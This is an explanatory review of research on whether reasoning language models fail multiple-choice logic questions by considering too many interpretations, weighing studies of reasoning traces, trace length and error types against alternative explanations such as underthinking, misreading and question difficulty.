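# Does considering too many interpretations make reasoning models fail logic questions?

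## The hypothesis and the questions it concerns

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Developers train models to do this because the extra text usually improves their results in mathematics, programming and logic. One hypothesis holds that the extra text can also cause errors on multiple-choice logic questions, because the model considers so many interpretations of the wording that it drifts away from the intended option and picks another. Reading a few chains of thought makes this explanation seem plausible, but a long, wandering one can also end in a wrong answer for other reasons.

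### Reasoning models and their traces

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its chain of thought private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone read its full chain of thought. Most research on the hypothesis starts from that text, called the reasoning trace.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's traces follow a regular order. The model restates the goal, breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer, then goes back over the problem in repeated "reconstruction cycles" before it settles on a final answer. Some cycles set the problem up in a new way. Others return to a set-up the trace has already covered, which the researchers call rumination. If a model takes up a new interpretation of a question late in its trace, it will probably do so in one of these cycles.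 Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much as R1 does, but OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

Users cannot see the full reasoning trace of many commercial models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared eight reasoning models and noted how much of the trace each one shows. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary, while DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B return the full trace. A summary can easily omit interpretations that the model considered and then dropped, which are what an investigator would be looking for.

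A model can learn this backtracking without anyone programming it in. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a precursor called R1-Zero with a reward that depended only on the final answer and the layout of the output, not on the content of the reasoning. For each question the model produced 16 outputs. An output earned 1 for accuracy if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each output's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 outputs are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes all the text of the right outputs more likely and all the text of the wrong ones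 less likely. If a right output happens to contain a "wait" and a second check that caught a mistake, training makes those more likely too.

Over some 10,000 training steps, R1-Zero's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer, and checking, reflection and the exploration of alternatives became common. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The model probably had some of these abilities before the training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that models can already backtrack before this training, and that training mostly teaches them when to do it. R1 also had some help learning these behaviours, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on sample traces chosen partly for their reflection and verification.

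This kind of reward does not penalize extra interpretations. A trace that considers six of them before choosing the right option gets the same reward as one that goes straight to it. But a trace that reaches the right option and then abandons it gets no accuracy reward, so training also discourages the failure the hypothesis describes. This applies to logic questions too, since the longer preprint of the same work, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 15,000 logic problems in R1's training data, including brain teasers and classical puzzles in multiple-choice form. If the failure persists after such training, the most likely reasons are that exploring interpretations helps more often than it hurts, or that the test questions differ from the training questions.

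### Multiple-choice logic questions

A typical question has a short passage, a task, and four or five options. The intended answer is the one option that the answer key marks as correct. The best-known source is the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Its questions have five options each, and it has had two scored logical reasoning sections since August 2024, according to LSAC, the council that runs it.

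Researchers mostly use two datasets built from exams of this type. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, collected 8,678 four-option questions from China's national civil service examination and had them translated into English, so the exact meaning of a word like "some" depends partly on the translation. Three postgraduate students averaged 86% on a sample of the questions. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, took 6,138 questions, mainly from the LSAT and the business-school test GMAT, and randomly deleted one wrong option from each to leave four.

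Logic questions involve several different tasks. In ReClor's test set, only 4.6% of the questions require the solver to find what follows logically from the passage, and another 5.6% require the option that the passage most strongly supports. Finding a flaw, a necessary assumption or a weakening fact is more common, at 11 to 12% each. Whether it helps to look for odd scenarios depends on the task. It is the right method when the answer must be true, because one scenario that fits the passage but makes an option false is enough to eliminate that option. It can mislead the solver when the answer only has to be the best supported option, because almost any option fails in some scenario.

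The LSAT's directions, as given in LSAC's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions*, warn that "more than one of the choices could conceivably answer the question" and tell candidates to choose the best. They also forbid assumptions that are "by commonsense standards implausible, superfluous, or incompatible with the passage". Reviewers check that each new question is unambiguous and has, in LSAC's words, "one and only one best answer". A candidate who notices several interpretations therefore has a rule for ranking them. Prompts given to models often omit this rule. Ku's plainest prompt, for example, contained the question and the five choices but not the directions.

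On 633 logical reasoning questions from ten older LSATs, the five strongest models Ku tested, all from 2025, scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces scored 54%. For strong models on the LSAT, the hypothesis can therefore explain at most the one or two questions in a hundred that they get wrong. Small models make many more errors that it could explain, but those errors also have many more possible causes.

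### An invented example

The following item is invented, and simpler than anything in a real exam.

> Some applicants were interviewed on Monday. Everyone interviewed on Monday was hired. Which must be true?
> (A) Some applicants were hired.
> (B) Some applicants were not hired.

The intended answer is A. In logic, "some" means "at least one", so at least one applicant had an interview on Monday and got the job. B does not follow, because every applicant may have had an interview on Monday.

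Each premise has a second reading, however. (A reading is one interpretation of a question's wording, premises or task.) In conversation "some" often suggests "not all". And a hasty reader may take "everyone interviewed on Monday was hired" to mean that the firm hired only those people. The two choices combine in four ways:

| "Some applicants" | "Everyone interviewed on Monday was hired" | Must A be true? | Must B be true? |
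|---|---|---|---|
| at least one, perhaps all | the firm may have hired others too | yes | no |
| at least one, perhaps all | the firm hired nobody else | yes | no |
| some but not all | the firm may have hired others too | yes | no |
| some but not all | the firm hired nobody else | yes | yes |

A follows in every row, as long as "some" in option A means "at least one". If the solver also reads "some" in the options as "some but not all", A no longer follows in the third row, because the firm may have hired everybody, and the question has no right answer there. B follows only in the last row, which takes both stretched readings. A follows there too, so the question has two right answers in that row. Someone writing a question with exactly one right answer cannot have intended either result.

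So a solver who has listed all four rows still has good reason to choose A, because it holds under every reading of the premises and fits the single-answer format. B requires two superfluous assumptions of the kind the LSAT directions rule out. A model that lists the rows and then picks B has made its mistake in weighing the readings, not in listing them.

Real questions contain both traps. Taking "everyone interviewed was hired" to mean "only those interviewed were hired" confuses a sufficient condition with a necessary one, and Yu and colleagues show a ReClor question whose correct answer describes that confusion. The double meaning of "some" appears in a LogiQA question about a factory. The question gives the premise that no employees in dormitory area A are textile workers and the conclusion that some employees in workshop B do not live in dormitory area A. The solver must supply the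 missing premise, which is "Some textile workers work in workshop B." One of the wrong options is "Some textile workers do not work in workshop B." In conversation, that option suggests that some textile workers do work there, which is the correct answer, so the solver must use the strict meaning of "some" to tell the two options apart.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models tend to favour the strict meaning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 200 short inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement sometimes differ. One pattern is "It might be raining. Therefore, it might not be raining." As with the step from "some" to "not all", people generally accept this inference although it is invalid in formal logic. Every model agreed with everyday judgement less than half the time on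 this pattern. The test did not include "some", but models with this habit should be fairly unlikely to fail the invented item. They would be more likely to fail a question whose answer key depends on the everyday reading.

### The hypothesis in four claims

If a model chooses B, the hypothesis consists of four claims about that run, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

1. The model generated several readings. If the trace contains only one interpretation of each premise, the model had nothing to drift between.
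2. The intended answer was available at some point. Had someone cut the trace off there and made the model reply at once, it would have chosen A.
3. A further reading displaced that answer. The move from A to B came from a new interpretation, and not from a slip in the deduction.
4. Without that reading, the model would have answered correctly. Remove the reading, let the model carry on, and it ends at A.

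When all four hold, the model has over-explored, meaning that considering further readings led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. Someone with the full trace can count the interpretations and see where the stated answer changes. Finding out whether the intended answer was available requires interrupting the model, because it may be able to give an answer that it has not yet written down. Finding out what the model would have done without a particular interpretation requires an experiment. A model strongly inclined towards B may have several ways to reach it, so if the experimenter blocks one, it may use another. Hu and colleagues also list unfaithfulness among the known faults of reasoning models, meaning that the written chain can differ from the computation behind the answer. An interpretation that appears just before the switch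 may therefore have played no part in it.

A model can also abandon a correct answer without considering a new interpretation of the question. In a food-web example from *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a study of what it calls harmful overthinking, the model first answers, correctly, that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It later changes its answer to herring, which its own causal reasoning does not support. Harmful overthinking includes logical errors like this one as well as errors caused by considering too many interpretations.

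### Other explanations for the same wrong answer

A model may list many interpretations without changing its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Research that Hu and colleagues summarise suggests this, finding that reflection during a run mostly confirms the first answer and rarely changes the final one. If so, a longer trace adds expense and time but does not explain the model's errors.

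Alternatively, the model may have misread the question at the outset, taking "everyone" to mean "only those" in its first line and never reconsidering. A fixed habit of interpretation would produce errors like this. Ozeki and colleagues found one in how reasoning models handle vacuous truth, the rule that an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. In their example, the premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is standing outside. Classical logic accepts this inference, but most people reject it, and the reasoning models agreed with most people close to 0% of the time. The study scored answers and did not track the order in which the models considered readings, but such a uniform result looks more like a fixed preference than the effect of considering too many readings.

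Under-exploration, the reverse of what the hypothesis proposes, occurs when the model rules out or never considers a possibility that the question allows. In the invented item, the possibility that every applicant had a Monday interview eliminates B, and a model that never writes it down may well choose B. Traces of this kind can still switch often between ideas. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), which examined QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, found more switching between lines of thought in wrong answers than in right ones. It attributed this to "underthinking", meaning that the models dropped promising lines before following them far enough. A trace full of "alternatively" may therefore reflect too little work on each idea, and a remedy that cut exploration short could lead to more wrong answers.

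Difficulty can also explain the pattern. Models produce long traces with many switches on hard questions, and they get those questions wrong more often. Longer traces would then be associated with more errors even if considering another interpretation never made a model change its answer.

There is also the possibility that the answer key is wrong and the model right.

Repeated sampling helps a little in telling these apart. Ku had GPT-5 answer each of 1,037 LSAT questions, including reading comprehension, five times. The first answer was wrong on about 28, and a majority vote over the five answers corrected 18. Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic, which better fits the ten that the vote did not correct. A faulty key or a rigid misreading should usually produce the same "wrong" answer each time, so most of the 18 corrected errors had a less stable cause. That cause may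 have been over-exploration, but the correct answers came from separate runs, so they do not show that the intended answer was ever available in the run that failed.

### How the meaning of "overthinking" widened

Researchers call most of this "overthinking", a term first used in the field to criticize wasted computation. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) reported that models like o1 used on average 1,953% more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than conventional models to answer "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in a single response. The first was correct and took 39 of the response's 901 tokens. The last two considered settings such as modular arithmetic, where the sum might be different. So the original example of overthinking already included alternative readings of a question, and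 the model still answered 5.

The results were similar across three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that later solutions add little. Their efficiency measure could hardly have shown later solutions doing harm, because it credited any response with at least one correct solution. A model that found the right answer and then abandoned it scored the same as one that found it at the same point and kept it.

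*Know When to Stop* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with naming the phenomenon, and the term has kept its original meaning. Guo and colleagues conceded that R1 reasons excessively on simple questions, and listed this under token efficiency. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (October 2025) still began by defining the phenomenon as lengthy reasoning that brings little or no gain in performance.

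Researchers also began to ask whether the surplus reasoning lowers accuracy as well as wasting computation. Marjanović and colleagues reported in April 2025 that R1's accuracy on mathematics problems falls when its reasoning runs past a "sweet spot" of length. By August, the survey *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) had included reduced accuracy in its definition of overthinking, along with delay and cost. *Know When to Stop* describes two competition mathematics problems on which a model found the correct solution partway through, left it for other approaches, often more than once, and used up its token allowance without giving a final answer.

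The detours in those two cases were other methods of solving the problem, not other interpretations of its wording. No known paper originated the claim that considering too many interpretations makes models fail logic questions. Its concern about lost answers comes from work done largely on mathematics, where the wording is seldom as open to interpretation as the word "some".

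## What labelled reasoning traces show

The most direct way to check the hypothesis is to read the traces behind wrong answers and sort the errors by type. Some researchers label the errors themselves, and others use a second model. The labels describe what a model wrote, but they don't show what it would have answered if it had considered fewer interpretations. A trace in which a correct answer appears and is later dropped is therefore only a possible case of over-exploration.

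### Correct answers that disappear

*PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an early observation that looks like strong support for the idea that considering too many interpretations makes models fail. DeepSeek-R1 retracted its answer 58 times in a single response to a puzzle from the paper's benchmark, ReasoningWeekly, which consists of 594 word puzzles that an American radio programme set its listeners. Another of the puzzles asks for a seven-letter food that turns into two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place ("brisket" becomes "risk" and "bet").

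R1's retractions look less like drift in the excerpt that Wu and colleagues print. R1 proposes Jesse Jackson, Woodrow Wilson, Eliot Ness and several other people, and correctly drops each one for not fitting the puzzle, usually because the name has the wrong number of letters. It kept trying names because it had not found the answer, and it solved only 36% of the puzzles overall. On 142 puzzles it wrote "I give up", and on 50 it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens at least once while still reasoning. A count of retractions therefore mostly measures hesitation, and it supports the hypothesis only if some of the retracted answers were right.

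In *Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a trace the right answer appears. Their tool, TRACE, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split a trace into "sub-thoughts" that each contain an answer. Gemini then labels whether each sub-thought verifies the last answer, corrects it, returns to an earlier path or branches into a new approach. TRACE turns every trace into a graph with one point per distinct answer, merges the graphs of similar questions, and marks how often each point holds the correct answer.

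The October 2025 preprint *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* analyses labelled reasoning traces from four large open models. It reports two main patterns in traces with at least three distinct answers. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 followed a pattern called "Late Landing". Their early answers were nearly always wrong and their last was usually right, but they then checked it far more than necessary. This is verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after reaching the correct answer but does not abandon it.

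Only the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was an "Explorer". The correct answer could appear at almost any point in its graphs, so the model sometimes reached it early and then tried alternatives. On one set of date problems, it scored 63% when the researchers made it answer after eight sub-thoughts and 53% when it reasoned to the end.

That ten-point gap is good evidence that the extra reasoning made this model answer fewer questions correctly. It is less clear that the model was considering different interpretations, because "branching out" covers any new approach, and on an arithmetic question that is usually another way to do the calculation. The date problems do have one real ambiguity, which is the choice of calendar. One sample question asks for the date 2,316 days after 18 November 1185, when Europe still used the Julian calendar, and the researchers mention confusion between calendars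 as a possible difficulty. The Julian and modern calendars give dates a day apart for an interval that crosses February 1300. A model that switches calendars partway through has changed its interpretation of the question, but the published patterns do not distinguish these switches from arithmetic mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that too much checking and exploring are the main causes of overthinking, which for them includes reasoning that doesn't change the answer. They also found that exploring can help. When a model backtracked and returned to an earlier answer, that answer was much more likely to be right. The questions were easy. The 2026 abstract lists arithmetic word problems, date arithmetic and three sets of factual questions, but not the logic grid puzzles that were in the preprint.

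In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more exact count, based on 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. One of their tasks, ZebraLogic, is a logic task in which the model works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and in PlanBench it plans a series of moves, such as restacking blocks.

A second Qwen model assigned each step of a trace one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking it or rejecting it. A program with fixed rules then built a tree of everything the first model had established so far, and worked out at each point whether a correct solution could still be reached. Because the program can detect a correct solution, nobody has to judge whether a trace "overthinks". Four language researchers checked a sample of the results. When the program marked a step as one where a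 model had found a correct solution and carried on, they agreed 77% of the time.

The table gives the main counts. A failing trace is one that ended wrong or ran out of tokens.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing traces that had contained a correct solution | 17% | 31% | 15% |
| Of those, traces in which the model then opened another branch | 52% | 90% | 97% |
| Of those, traces that ended with a wrong answer | 13% | 54% | 77% |
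| Of those, traces that ran out of tokens | 67% | 34% | 1% |

The model had a correct solution but gave a wrong answer in about 2% of its failures on ZebraLogic, 17% in the 24 Game and 11% on PlanBench (the first row multiplied by the third). This does happen, then, but it is rarest on ZebraLogic, the logic task. In most ZebraLogic failures (783 of 877), the model reached the 8,192-token limit rather than giving a wrong answer.

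Exploration may not be why these models lost the solutions they had reached. Most of their traces open a new branch after the solution, but two-thirds of them, across the three tasks, also contain an invalid deduction at or after the solution. When a model opens a new branch and then makes an invalid deduction, the labels do not show which one made it lose the answer. Li and colleagues describe this group of traces as "a count, not a gain", and they did not test whether stopping the model in time would have preserved its solutions.

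Continuing to reason after finding a correct solution was usually harmless. The odds of a wrong final answer in these traces were 0.08 times those in other traces of the same length on the same task. Much of that difference is a selection effect, because a model can continue past a correct solution only if it has found one. Still, models generally kept the correct solutions they found, and their later checks wrongly rejected a correct solution in under 1% of cases.

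Li and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, counting words like "alternatively" as signs of a premature switch. In half of the switches marked by such words, the model was right to switch because the branch it left could no longer lead to a solution. The shortcut therefore mistakes many sensible switches for premature ones.

These results carry over to exam questions only in part. Each clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle has one meaning, so the branches are guesses about who lives where, not interpretations of the wording. Misreading was still common. The researchers read wrong answers that fitted none of their error types and found a misread clue or starting position in about four in five of the traces. Other wrong traces contained one just as often. The 1.7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 continued after reaching a solution about as often as the 8-billion one, so this behaviour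 may not disappear as models grow. But the study covers only the Qwen3 family.

### What kind of error it was

Another approach starts from questions that a model gets right without reasoning and wrong with it. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 6,828 multiple-choice science questions to Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, two small models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Switching reasoning on turned a right answer into a wrong one on 1.05% of the questions for Qwen and 7.50% for Hunyuan. It turned a wrong answer into a right one more often, on 10.91% of the questions for Qwen and 20.45% for Hunyuan.

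The losses are few, but they make up a good part of the remaining errors. Of the questions Qwen got wrong with reasoning on, it got 28% right with reasoning off. For Hunyuan, the figure was 44%. Chance probably accounts for some of these losses, since a model guessing between two options can easily be right in one mode and wrong in the other.

Zhao and colleagues sorted these errors into five types but did not say whether people or a model assigned the labels. The first type, "over-analysis and misinterpretation", covers reasoning that becomes too detailed or focuses on a secondary aspect of the problem and misses the main one. Despite its name, this type is broader than the hypothesis, because a model can make such an error while considering only one interpretation. "Indecision and flawed prioritization" is closer to the hypothesis. It covers cases where the model finds several interpretations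 or lines of reasoning and fails to prioritize the most relevant one. The other three types are applying a rule where it does not belong, getting facts wrong, and reasoning correctly but giving the wrong final answer.

No single type of error predominated. Zhao and colleagues report that over-analysis and misapplied rules were prominent in both models, and that factual errors were more common in Hunyuan. They do not single out indecision. The study confirms that reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. It also suggests that considering too many interpretations is one of several causes, and probably not the largest.

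The same researchers also tested the effect of putting a bad interpretation in the prompt. One question asks whether the remark "nobody goes there anymore: it's too crowded," made about a restaurant, is an example of apostrophe or paradox. A misleading note before the question defines a paradox as mere exaggeration. Such notes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points with reasoning on and by 10 to 12 with it off. Reasoning therefore made the model more vulnerable to a bad definition, although it still scored about three points higher with reasoning than without. The hypothesis, however, concerns interpretations that a model generates itself, which might affect its answers less than a definition in the prompt.

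In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people label the reasoning traces in 1,080 answers from six models: DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models trained to imitate it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions required facts from several documents, such as the dates needed to work out which of two people lived longer. The annotators compared the documents each model used with the ones it needed. They also marked an answer as "overthinking" if the model brought in details that did not help or kept checking the same thing. The share of a model's answers marked this way ranged from 12% to 41% on the two easier sets of questions and from 37% to 62% on the hardest.

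Yadav and colleagues call overthinking "a systematic driver of reasoning collapse". They write that on the easier sets it "almost always results in incorrect answers", which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. On the easiest set, nearly all of the models' final answers were correct, yet the annotators marked 19% to 41% of them as overthinking, so most of the marked answers must have been right. The figures better fit the reverse claim, that wrong answers were usually marked as overthinking, and the difficulty of the questions alone could explain that.

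Another result from the same study counts against the hypothesis. The annotators noted whether irrelevant steps came before or among the necessary steps, or after the model had completed them. Wrong answers were more common when the irrelevant steps came early. Over-exploration should mainly produce late ones, because a model has to reach the correct answer before it can abandon it. The annotators also recorded when a model misread the question in its first few steps, which is different from drifting away from a correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model did this on 30% of the questions that depended on an unstated link between facts.

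In the first round, trained annotators struggled to tell overthinking apart from reasoning that was merely long and wrong. Their agreement rose substantially as the team tightened its definitions over two more rounds. The researchers then gave the annotators' guidelines to a model, GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels matched the human ones on 93% of one model's answers to the easiest questions, but on only 47% of another model's answers to the hardest. A model may well label reasoning as overthinking just because it is long and wrong, in which case the label adds no information beyond the length of the reasoning and whether the answer was correct.

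Better labelling would not fix the problem that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Yadav and colleagues cite research suggesting that models often write their reasoning to justify an answer they have already reached. In an example from ReasoningWeekly, R1 was given a puzzle about changing the middle letter of a five-letter word. It tried "cabin" and "bread", wrote "No. I give up", and then answered "penne", a word that does not appear in its reasoning. A labeller could list everything R1 considered in that trace and still not know where the answer came from.

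### Possibilities that models miss

Other evidence suggests that models often consider too little. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MuSoBench, a benchmark of 1,700 problems that ask for every solution. The model must either list all the timetables that avoid a clash or find all the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. Given the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 5, it should return 5 alone, 1 with 4, and 2 with 3. The researchers scored the answers and the models' stated confidence, but did not label the traces.

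Models that reasoned briefly found few of the solutions but were confident that they had found them all. Reasoning models did better, but often not well. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on found 10% of the valid timetables and 21% of the subsets. When the researchers pooled its answers from 32 runs, those figures rose to about 50%, so the model could find many solutions that it did not list in a typical run.

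Guan and colleagues blame "cognitive rigidity", meaning that the reasoning settles too early on a narrow set of paths. As preliminary evidence, they report that attention in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where they think the core reasoning happens, was more widely spread when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. More exploration improved the answers on these tasks, partly because questions that ask for every solution reward exploration in a way that questions with one right answer do not.

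Among studies that label errors, the strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tests much newer models on logic problems. It started with 228 short problems in Chinese, written by undergraduates who had taken logic courses. A team of AI agents made the problems harder by adding branches, misleading premises, several names for the same person, "what if" questions and situations with more than one possible outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then each translated the finished problems into formal rules, and logic software, rather than the agents, computed the answers from those rules. A human expert checked both translations against the text. The main set contains 195 problems with 922 sub-questions.

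The software can search every case, but its results depend on the translation. When the two translations led to the same answer, the expert still had to correct both for 27% of the questions and judged the text ambiguous for another 14%. So two strong models from mid-2026, working separately, fairly often made mistakes on the same text while agreeing on the answer. If they had drifted randomly between interpretations, they would have reached different answers more often. A reading habit that the models share more likely explains many of these cases.

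Seven models then answered the questions directly, without tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another model, sorted each wrong answer into one of nine classes. The table shows the three largest classes as shares of each model's errors. Its second column shows the share of problems on which the model got every sub-question right.

| Model | Fully correct problems | Misses valid cases | Adds invalid cases | Misreads a rule or condition |
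|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 41.7% | 11.8% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 49.7% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 44.6% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 41.4% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 44.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |

The six smaller classes include miscounting, mixing up the real and hypothetical situations, and writing down the wrong final answer. Another, confusing "possible" with "necessary" or "some" with "all", accounts for 9.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors and less than 5% of any other model's.

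Missing and extra cases together make up 50% to 64% of each model's errors. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol miss valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they add invalid ones. The researchers infer that models tend to rule out possibilities too early, which is under-exploration. Even if every extra case and every misread rule came from considering too many interpretations, which surely overstates the effect, missing cases would still outnumber the two together for every model but GPT-5.6 Sol.

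GPT-5.6 Sol added invalid cases about as often as it missed valid ones, but this doesn't show that models over-explore more as they improve. It got only 7.4% of the sub-questions wrong. If the shares in the table apply to that figure, it added invalid cases on about 2% of the sub-questions and missed valid ones on about 1.7%. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives about 2.5% and 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, therefore missed far fewer valid cases than Kimi K3 and added invalid ones about as rarely.

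On questions that asked for a list or a count, GLM-5.3 made errors 2.3 times as often when the correct answer was large as when it was small, and Doubao made them 1.9 times as often. These two models seem to lose track when there are more possibilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the correct answer was large.

One reason not to read these figures as a refutation is that a missed case can itself result from an extra reading. In the invented item about the job applicants, a model that switches to reading "some" as "some but not all" drops the case in which every applicant had an interview on Monday. A labeller who sees only the model's list of cases will record a missed possibility. *HyperLogic* describes the labelling model as sorting "incorrect responses" and does not mention showing it the traces, so the labelling model may have been unable to detect such a switch.

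The benchmark also removes much of the ambiguity that the hypothesis is about. A reviewing agent sent questions back if two reasonable interpretations gave different answers, and the expert clarified or excluded any ambiguous problems that remained. The agents that rewrote the problems also deliberately added situations in which the solver must keep several outcomes open. The test is therefore more likely to catch models that settle too early than models that waver over an ambiguous word.

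*HyperLogic* uses open questions, in which the model has to list the cases, count them or decide whether something is possible. A list is wrong if any case is missing, but a missing case matters on a multiple-choice question only if it would have changed the model's choice. In the invented item, a model that overlooks the case in which every applicant had a Monday interview may choose B, but one that overlooks the case in which only half of them had one will still choose A.

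## Reasoning length and accuracy

The most cited support for the over-exploration hypothesis comes from counting the tokens in traces, which, unlike labelling them, doesn't require judging what they contain. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces than right ones, and accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then falls. Over-exploration would produce both patterns if the extra text consisted of extra interpretations, but so would several other causes.

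### How strong the correlation is

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models, both with 1.5 billion parameters, answer thousands of mathematics questions ten times each. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one model's wrong responses averaged 6,521 tokens and its correct ones 2,907. For the other model, the averages were 6,106 and 2,460. Wrong responses were also longer on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but for one model the gap was only about 180 tokens.

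The researchers then ranked the ten responses to each question by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. One model was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, and its accuracy declined for longer responses. The other was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted words like "wait", "however" and "alternatively" in 6,023 responses from one of these two models. The wrong responses contained twice as many of them as the right ones. The difference in length may again explain this, even if the model didn't waver more when it was wrong. In Su and colleagues' MATH results, the same model's wrong responses were 2.2 times as long as its right ones, so a model that wrote "wait" at a constant rate would have produced a similar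 difference.

Larger models vary in how much their accuracy falls in their longest answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH, into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% in its best groups, the third and fourth shortest, and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best.

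In *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), accuracy on logic problems also fell with response length, from 94.66% among the shortest responses to below 40% among the longest. The researchers took longer responses as a sign of harder problems.

Other results show no correlation between length and accuracy, or a positive one. On *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, most models' right and wrong answers did not differ detectably in length. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, whose right answers were longer. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for right answers and 5,532 for wrong ones, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570.

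The correlation also seems to be weaker on multiple-choice questions than in mathematics. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used length alone to classify equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would succeed half the time. For DeepSeek-R1, they correctly classified 77% of responses to hard MATH problems and 63% of responses to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For four other models, they correctly classified 55% to 64% of MMLU-Pro responses.

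### Hard questions and early mistakes

Difficulty is the most obvious other cause, since hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe or intend. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks and least clearly on the simplest. The researchers concluded that complexity triggers counterproductive reasoning, but difficulty alone could produce the same pattern.

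However, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that many questions that draw long traces need little or no written reasoning, and that several models agree on which questions these are. Su and colleagues also found that their two models did not consistently write more on questions that both always failed than on questions that only one always failed. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, because the models did not extend their reasoning on the questions that most required it.

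Comparing a model's different attempts at the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generated 16 traces for each question and subtracted the question's average length from each one, so a trace counts as long only if it is longer than the model's average for that question. Shorter traces were still right more often. Su and colleagues' ranking also compares attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the decline they found among the longest responses.

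*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that response length had little effect on easy questions, where accuracy stayed high at almost any length, or on the hardest ones, where it stayed low. Length mattered on questions that the model could solve some of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when the response was about as long as a typical correct response or slightly shorter, and it fell when responses were shorter or longer than that.

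Even among responses to the same question, a long trace may result from an error rather than cause it. *Re²* (2026) compared long and short responses to the same problem and found that the long ones typically contained a serious mistake near the beginning, from which the model rarely recovered. The researchers also had models continue from shortened versions of wrong responses. For most of these responses, continuing from only the first 20% already lowered accuracy considerably.

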